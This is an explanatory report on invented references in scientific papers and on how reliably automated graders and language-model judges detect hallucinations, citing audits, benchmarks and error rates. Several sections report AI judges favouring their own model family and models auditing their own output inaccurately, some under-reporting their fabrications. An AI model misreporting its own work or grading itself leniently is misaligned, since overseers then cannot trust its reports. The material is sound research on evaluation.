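GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Its staff reviewed the flagged citations and confirmed that 100 were invented. These appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 fabricated references by type. Sixty-six were wholly invented, including one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four used a working identifier that belongs to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible but nonexistent title.

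The 66% share of wholly invented references covers only the citations that GPTZero caught, and wholly invented works are easier to catch than altered ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), a hand-checked audit of 50 survey papers on language models, found that nine of the 13 fabricated references were mixtures. Both samples are small, but the true share of wholly invented references may well be below two-thirds.

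One of the 66 had already appeared in an early version of another group's preprint. Ansari suggests a model learned it from there, but an author could just as easily have copied it by hand.

A second audit of the same conference found many more references that were likely invented. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report in *Phantom References* that roughly one NeurIPS 2025 paper in 20 contains at least two. They used their own tool, RefChecker, which searches the web for references it can't find in databases.

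That figure is sensitive to small error rates in the checker. If each paper has 50 references, a checker that wrongly flags 0.7% of sound references at random will flag two or more references in 5% of papers, even if none of the references are invented. False alarms probably don't explain the whole result, because Russinovich and colleagues also found increases after ChatGPT's release at several conferences. But they could explain part of the gap between this audit and GPTZero's, in which people confirmed every flag.

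### What current tools catch and miss

The table gives the results for all five free tools that Badalova and Mayr tested. The "problematic" references include real works with wrong details.

| | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
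| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Nearly a third of the references in this test set were problematic. If only 2% were, and the error rates stayed the same, between 2% and 4% of each tool's flags would be correct. HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were not useful on this test. This may be because it is designed for papers in one conference format.

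RefChecker's rate here can't apply to the NeurIPS audit, where RefChecker classed less than about 1% of references as likely fabricated. That audit counted only references to nonexistent works and references with badly wrong author lists.

Checking references in two stages helps a lot. Kim and colleagues had a rule-based program settle the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they caught 99% of the bad references in the benchmark and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. Kim and colleagues call these results an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. Even at that false-flag rate, checking the Lancet team's 97.1 million references would produce about 3.6 million false flags.

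Most tools miss small changes to real works. The hardest cases for the language models Kim and colleagues tested were titles with one or two altered words and real titles paired with another paper's authors. Models also tend to flag unfamiliar references. GPT-5.1's false-flag rate rose from 41% in the main test to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. A checker with this tendency could report a rise in fabrication just because the papers were newer.

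Software sometimes flags real citations because it misreads the paper. İlter first reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 surveys were "phantoms", then rechecked them using the papers' source files. None of the 939 flagged citations was fabricated. The original software had included text beyond the end of some DOIs and had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. The corrected rate was 0.14% (13 of 9,012), and nine of the 13 were in papers that the first version had failed to read.

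### Why these audits give no rate for any model

An invented reference reaches a journal only if a model supplied it and the author, the editor and the reviewers all left it in. The rate in published papers is roughly a product of three numbers, and very different values give the same 0.27%:

| References that come from models | Invented among those | Inventions left in | Invented among all references |
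|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 30% | 0.27% |
| 27% | 2% | 50% | 0.27% |

The models in the second row are nine times as reliable as those in the first. The audits don't identify which papers used a model or which model they used. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations in arXiv submissions pass moderation, and that 85.3% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version. But no audit of finished papers can count the invented references that authors delete before submitting. The increase since 2023 could come entirely from wider use of models, even if every new model invented fewer references than the last.

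Some of the references may not come from models. The Lancet team mentions other possible explanations, including deliberate misconduct, changes in indexing and *paper mills*, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. It found two authors who shared 11 papers in one surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects such as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

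The timing of the rise doesn't establish that language models caused it. Zhao and colleagues argue that because papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, the effect of language models should appear from mid-2024. But ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so that delay would put the effect in mid-2023. The team suggests that the later rise followed the arrival of AI search and research tools, which is possible but untested.

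The distribution of unmatched references across papers is better evidence. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. That looks more like many authors accepting an occasional bad suggestion from a language model than a few mills producing worthless papers. Science and engineering may be different, since 27 papers there contained more than a third of all flagged references. Mills can use language models too, so the two explanations overlap.

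### The cost of a false flag

In 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, listed hallucinated references as an example of such evidence, according to 404 Media. After the ban, authors must get new work accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before they can post it on arXiv. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv finds suspect papers partly with a detection algorithm and typically holds all co-authors responsible.

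Suppose a checker wrongly flags one in 1,000 genuine references and screens 10,000 papers with 40 references each. At the Lancet audit's rate for early 2026, about 36 of the papers would contain a fabricated reference. The checker would also flag about 390 papers that contain none, so automatic bans would punish more than ten innocent groups of authors for every guilty one.

Conferences that reject papers for invented references have therefore had people check the flags. ICLR (2026), another AI conference, found that its software had a significant false positive rate. For example, it flagged references to foreign papers whose titles had been translated into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission, and authors could appeal. ACL (2026), a conference on language processing, rejected over 100 previously accepted papers after its experts confirmed that works they cited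 did not exist.

Human review can establish that a cited work doesn't exist, but not whether a person or a machine invented it. That distinction matters under arXiv's rule but not under ACL's, which treats both cases alike. A wrong title can also have an innocent source. Xu and colleagues found one repeated in several papers that may have come from a website's own citation button.

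## Tests of the graders themselves

Researchers can measure how often a grader is wrong only if they already know what is invented in the texts it grades. They mostly plant errors in sound text or have people label what models wrote. The choice of method can change the result a lot. In one study, the same grader caught 92% of planted fabrications but only 59% of those that models had produced unprompted.

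### Planted errors and invented entries

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of sound and hallucinated samples in English and Chinese. HaluText, the part made of ordinary prose, has two sets. For HaluReal, language models changed details in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. In one passage, the Israeli music duo Red Axes, formed in 2010, became a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. For HaluFake, the models wrote encyclopedia-style entries about things that don't exist, such as lunar ceremonies in the "Kingdom of Virell".

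To decide which errors to plant, the team studied what models get wrong when they write descriptions from memory. Numbers and dates appeared especially often in hallucinated claims, but this doesn't show that graders are more likely to miss such errors. The count also includes correct dates that appear in false claims.

Fourteen models then graded the texts without web search. They could answer "hallucinated", "not hallucinated" or "uncertain", and "uncertain" earned half a point. On HaluReal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at about 85% in both languages. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50% because the set is balanced.

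The table shows some of the English results. The last three columns follow from the recall and uncertainty rates that Qiu and colleagues report.

| | HaluReal accuracy | HaluFake: flagged | HaluFake: uncertain | HaluFake: passed as sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
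| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 85.2% | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flags 7% of invented entries if "uncertain" doesn't count as a flag and 100% if it does. Qiu and colleagues suggest that stronger models answer "uncertain" more often because they are better at recognizing gaps in their knowledge. The prompt may be a simpler explanation. Its example of an uncertain verdict was a sentence about an obscure regional novelist winning an obscure prize. HaluFake entries closely resemble that sentence, so a model that follows examples closely would answer "uncertain" to them.

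HaluFake also contains no sound entries, so a grader that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Qwen3-8B may come close to doing that, since it flagged 95% of the invented entries but was barely better than chance on HaluReal. Adding entries about real but obscure things would reveal graders that flag nearly everything.

The fourteen graders' average recall on HaluText was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. Subtle errors were unexpectedly easier to catch than moderate ones, probably because the recipe for subtle Wikipedia passages could add an invented detail to a passage that already contained changes, which gave graders more to find. Graders were much worse at locating errors than at noticing that a text had one. For moderate errors, the F1 score for picking out the false words was 39.5%, so many correct flags on whole passages were probably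 based on the wrong words.

HaluAgent, the other part of the benchmark, tests graders on logs of AI agents. The team altered one step of a real log, for example by having the agent report an author's ID as 8 when the database had returned 5. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy in English, at 72%. In Chinese, 13 of the 14 graders scored below 55%. Graders missed errors in the agent's planning most often. Some of the labels are doubtful because a human check found only 84% of the Chinese alterations valid, compared with about 98% for HaluText.

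Planted errors can still be useful for choosing a grader. Across the fourteen models, accuracy on English HaluText correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on errors that models made naturally. For agent logs, the correlation was only 0.17. Even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't show that accuracy is equally high on both kinds of error, so a sensitivity measured on planted errors may not apply to real ones.

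### Asking about falsehood or about invention

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, separated two questions that many graders combine. For the first, the grader judged whether a response contained a claim that reliable evidence shows to be false, and was told to ignore claims that are merely hard to verify. For the second, it looked for invented things, claims that no reliable source can confirm, and overclaims, and was told to ignore wrong details about real things.

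They asked GPT-6 Sol and five *decision models*, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, both questions. None of the graders received search results. Some of the responses came from FAVABench, where people had marked the errors that ChatGPT and Llama made. Others came from HADTest, where GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each faulty response.

The same sound responses appeared under both questions, 153 from FAVABench and 1,124 from HADTest. Every flag on them counts as a false alarm.

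| Sound responses flagged | FAVABench: contradiction | FAVABench: fabrication | HADTest: contradiction | HADTest: fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% | 22% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 48% | 27% | 19% |
| pplx (Perplexity) | 42% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 27% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 24% | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| jev (TypeSafe AI) | 29% | 34% | 8% | 20% |

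GPT-6 Sol flagged more than twice as many sound FAVABench responses when asked about contradictions as when asked about fabrications. Annotators may have missed some real errors, in which case some of the flags behind the 48% would be correct. But jev raised more false alarms on the fabrication question, so no single correction would convert one question's rate into the other's. Liu and colleagues tested only one wording of each question, so their results don't show how much paraphrasing a question would change the rates.

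The gap between planted and natural errors is just as large. GPT-6 Sol's sensitivity to fabrications was 92% on HADTest, where the errors were planted, and 59% on FAVABench, where they occurred naturally. One of HADTest's planted fabrications was a "chromoflare device" listed among the great inventions of the 20th century. FAVABench's fabrication category includes subjective statements presented as fact, which may explain part of the drop. If 5% of responses contained a fabrication, about 41% of GPT-6 Sol's flags would be correct at its HADTest error rates, and about 12% at its FAVABench rates.

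Graders with the same overall accuracy can make different errors and so report different rates. On answers written from supplied documents, pplx and GPT-6 Sol both had a *balanced accuracy* of 82.7%, which is the average of the percentages of hallucinated and sound answers classified correctly. But pplx missed 31.5% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If 5% of answers were hallucinated, pplx would flag about 6% of all answers and GPT-6 Sol about 32%.

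Sensitivity also depends on how many errors an answer contains. In the same test, pplx caught 57% of answers with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more. A response-level grader like this would catch a larger share of the faulty answers from a model that makes many errors per answer, so it would exaggerate the gap between that model and one whose faulty answers contain just one error. Discarding low-confidence verdicts wouldn't help much with GPT-6 Sol, which stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong verdicts.

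### Detectors that use no outside evidence

Some detectors apply to long answers the repetition check that Naser and *GhostCite* used on references, on the assumption that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it invents. They ask the same model the same question several times, split each answer into facts and compare the facts across the samples. A simple score for one fact is

$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{samples that repeat the fact}}{\text{all samples}}.$$

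In this example, which uses made-up counts, the model answers the question about the history of epidemiology ten more times, and the detector flags any fact that scores above 0.5.

| Fact in the original answer | Samples that repeat it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow traced the outbreak to the Broad Street pump | 10 | 0 | correctly passed |
| Hartwell and Pryce published a study in 1987 | 1 | 0.9 | correctly flagged |
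| Snow died in 1868 | 9 | 0.1 | wrongly passed |
| A true but obscure detail of Snow's career | 2 | 0.8 | wrongly flagged |

The score measures how consistently the model produces a claim, so a false claim can pass if the model repeats it often enough. If other papers had copied the invented reference to the study by Hartwell and Pryce, and the model's training data contained several of those copies, the study might appear in nine of ten samples and pass. At a temperature of zero, the samples would be almost identical, so nearly every invented claim would pass.

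Long texts cause further problems. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* criticises earlier methods because they fail to match corresponding facts across samples and ignore how facts depend on one another. Its detector represents each text as a graph of linked facts. Suppose most samples state that people on upper floors died at half the rate, but each cites a different study. A detector that checks only the finding would pass it, but a graph can show that the finding is linked to Hartwell and Pryce only once. A relation-graph detector published in the Findings of ACL 2026 takes a similar approach, and its developers tested it on LHD, a benchmark for long texts. However, the samples' graphs will also match if every sample links the same invented finding to the same invented study.

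### A biography checked by its subject

Researchers rarely know the truth about every claim in a text. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus avoided this problem by asking models for his own biography, then reading every answer and counting the incorrect facts. The paper gives the number of models as 29, but its ranking has 33 entries. Thirteen entries had no errors, while Grok 4 had nine, including invented awards and the wrong PhD supervisor.

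Monperrus then tested whether five models could grade the biographies. Each model received one biography and a list of the false facts found across all the biographies, and had to identify which of those facts appeared in the one it was given.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7% | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 92.0% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.7% | 87.5% | 0.74 |
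| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.3% | 57.0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.4% | 34.0% | 0.29 |

The best F1 score, 0.93, is for matching a text against an answer key. Finding errors without a key is much harder, and Monperrus notes that the judges can't detect inventions missing from the key. Even with the key, more than a third of GPT-5.2's flags were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro could recognise false statements about Monperrus, but it still made four errors when it wrote the biography.

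The samples were small. The exact percentages fit 88 known errors for the top three judges and 100 for the other two, which suggests that the judges didn't all grade the same biographies. With 88 errors, a sensitivity of 87.5% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is too wide to separate the top three by sensitivity.

Using a single subject also limits what the benchmark can show about the writers. Each model is ranked on one answer about one academic. If a biography makes 20 claims, all correct, the model's true error rate for such claims could still be as high as about 14%. The ranking counts errors per biography, which favours short answers. GPT-5 Nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times the length, and made at least ten. A model might also do well on a computer scientist with a public record and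 badly on a nurse or a local politician. Future models may learn the correct answers from the paper, which prints them next to many of the errors. Monperrus proposes adding more researchers as subjects, which would help with most of these problems while keeping the certainty about the facts.

### Do graders favour their own model family?

A Qwen judge that prefers answers from Qwen models may be biased, or the answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities for four open-weight model families. Judges from each family chose between pairs of answers, and no judge assessed its own text. A simple comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look very biased (16 percentage points) and Yi unbiased, but most of that contrast arose because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test and Yi's the weakest.

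The team therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, where 50% is an even split.

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This may be partly because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, measured per word piece. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. Hiding the writer's name therefore can't do much to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

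Other studies found weaker or mixed family bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families higher, but Llama 3 8B scored its own text lower. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), two judges slightly favoured their own model, one was neutral and one did the opposite, but the study was too small to detect a modest bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to give their own family lower failure rates. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) controlled for answer quality and question difficulty and found no significant preference in any of three families. Family bias seems to be real for some judges and tasks, but its size in one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

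Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores and preferences, and none of it measures flags for fabrication. The closest case is *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), in which models flagged improper shortcuts in solutions to science problems. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models'. The paper calls this mild self-leniency, but GPT-5.2's solutions may simply have contained fewer shortcuts. Two outside auditors flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 was harsher on its own work than they were. The project later barred models from auditing themselves, which prevents any self-leniency from affecting the results.

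Even a small bias would distort measured fabrication rates. Suppose 5% of claims are fabricated and the specificity of the example grader introduced earlier rises from 95% to 97% on text from its own model family. It would then flag 7.1% of that family's claims instead of 9%. A model from that family would seem to fabricate about a fifth less than an equally reliable model from another family.

### Models that audit themselves

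Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, compared models' audits of their own text with an outside judge's. They studied invented facts about users, so the results may not apply to invented facts about the world. Twelve models each received three facts about a fictional person and completed tasks such as writing a letter of recommendation. Each model then labelled the claims in its own response, and Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the twelve, labelled them independently. The rates below combine fabrications with claims based on stereotypes.

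| | Model's own audit | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so models that reported fewer problems tended to have more according to the outside judge. The 95% interval (−0.90 to +0.06) is too wide to establish that self-audits reverse the order, but it makes it unlikely that they get the order right. The self-reported rates ranged from 13% to 58%, and the outside judge's only from 35% to 49%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how strictly they label their own claims, which would explain much of the spread in self-reported rates.

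Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from a single model. The outside judge rated some of each model's responses worse than that model's median and others better. Given one of each, the model's own audit identified the worse one 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A company could therefore use self-audits to decide which of a model's responses to check first.

The outside judge was fairly reliable on this task. A human annotator, who saw neither its labels nor the models' names, agreed with it on whether a claim was acceptable in 95% of 400 cases. But this was only one annotator, and the figure pools all the models, so it can't rule out leniency towards Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate. All twelve models had high rates partly because of the tasks. One asked the model to describe the user's home, and almost any specific answer had to go beyond the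 three facts.

### What a grader report needs

A grader's flags are usable only if its developers have tested it on a labelled sample of the kind of text it will grade. For long reports, the sample should contain errors that models made in long reports, and people should label both flagged and unflagged claims. Such samples are hard to find. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues listed properties that a benchmark for detectors should have and found no benchmark with all of them. Tests with long source documents were especially scarce, partly because long texts are hard to label.

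The report should also give sensitivity and specificity separately for each model family. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point would require people to label about 1,800 sound claims per family. Labelling about 450 would give a margin of two points, which is too wide to estimate a true rate near 5% precisely, as with the example grader.

At least two people should label the same claims independently, and the report should give how often they agreed with each other as well as with the grader. Agreement with the grader alone, like the 87.9% for HalluHard, doesn't show how many of the disagreements were the grader's errors. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two annotators chose the same verdict on only 66.5% of pairs of answers. People should agree more easily on whether a cited study exists than on which answer is better, but long texts also contain vague and unverifiable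 claims. If two careful people disagree about 10% of the claims, their labels are too uncertain to show whether a grader's specificity is 93% or 97%.
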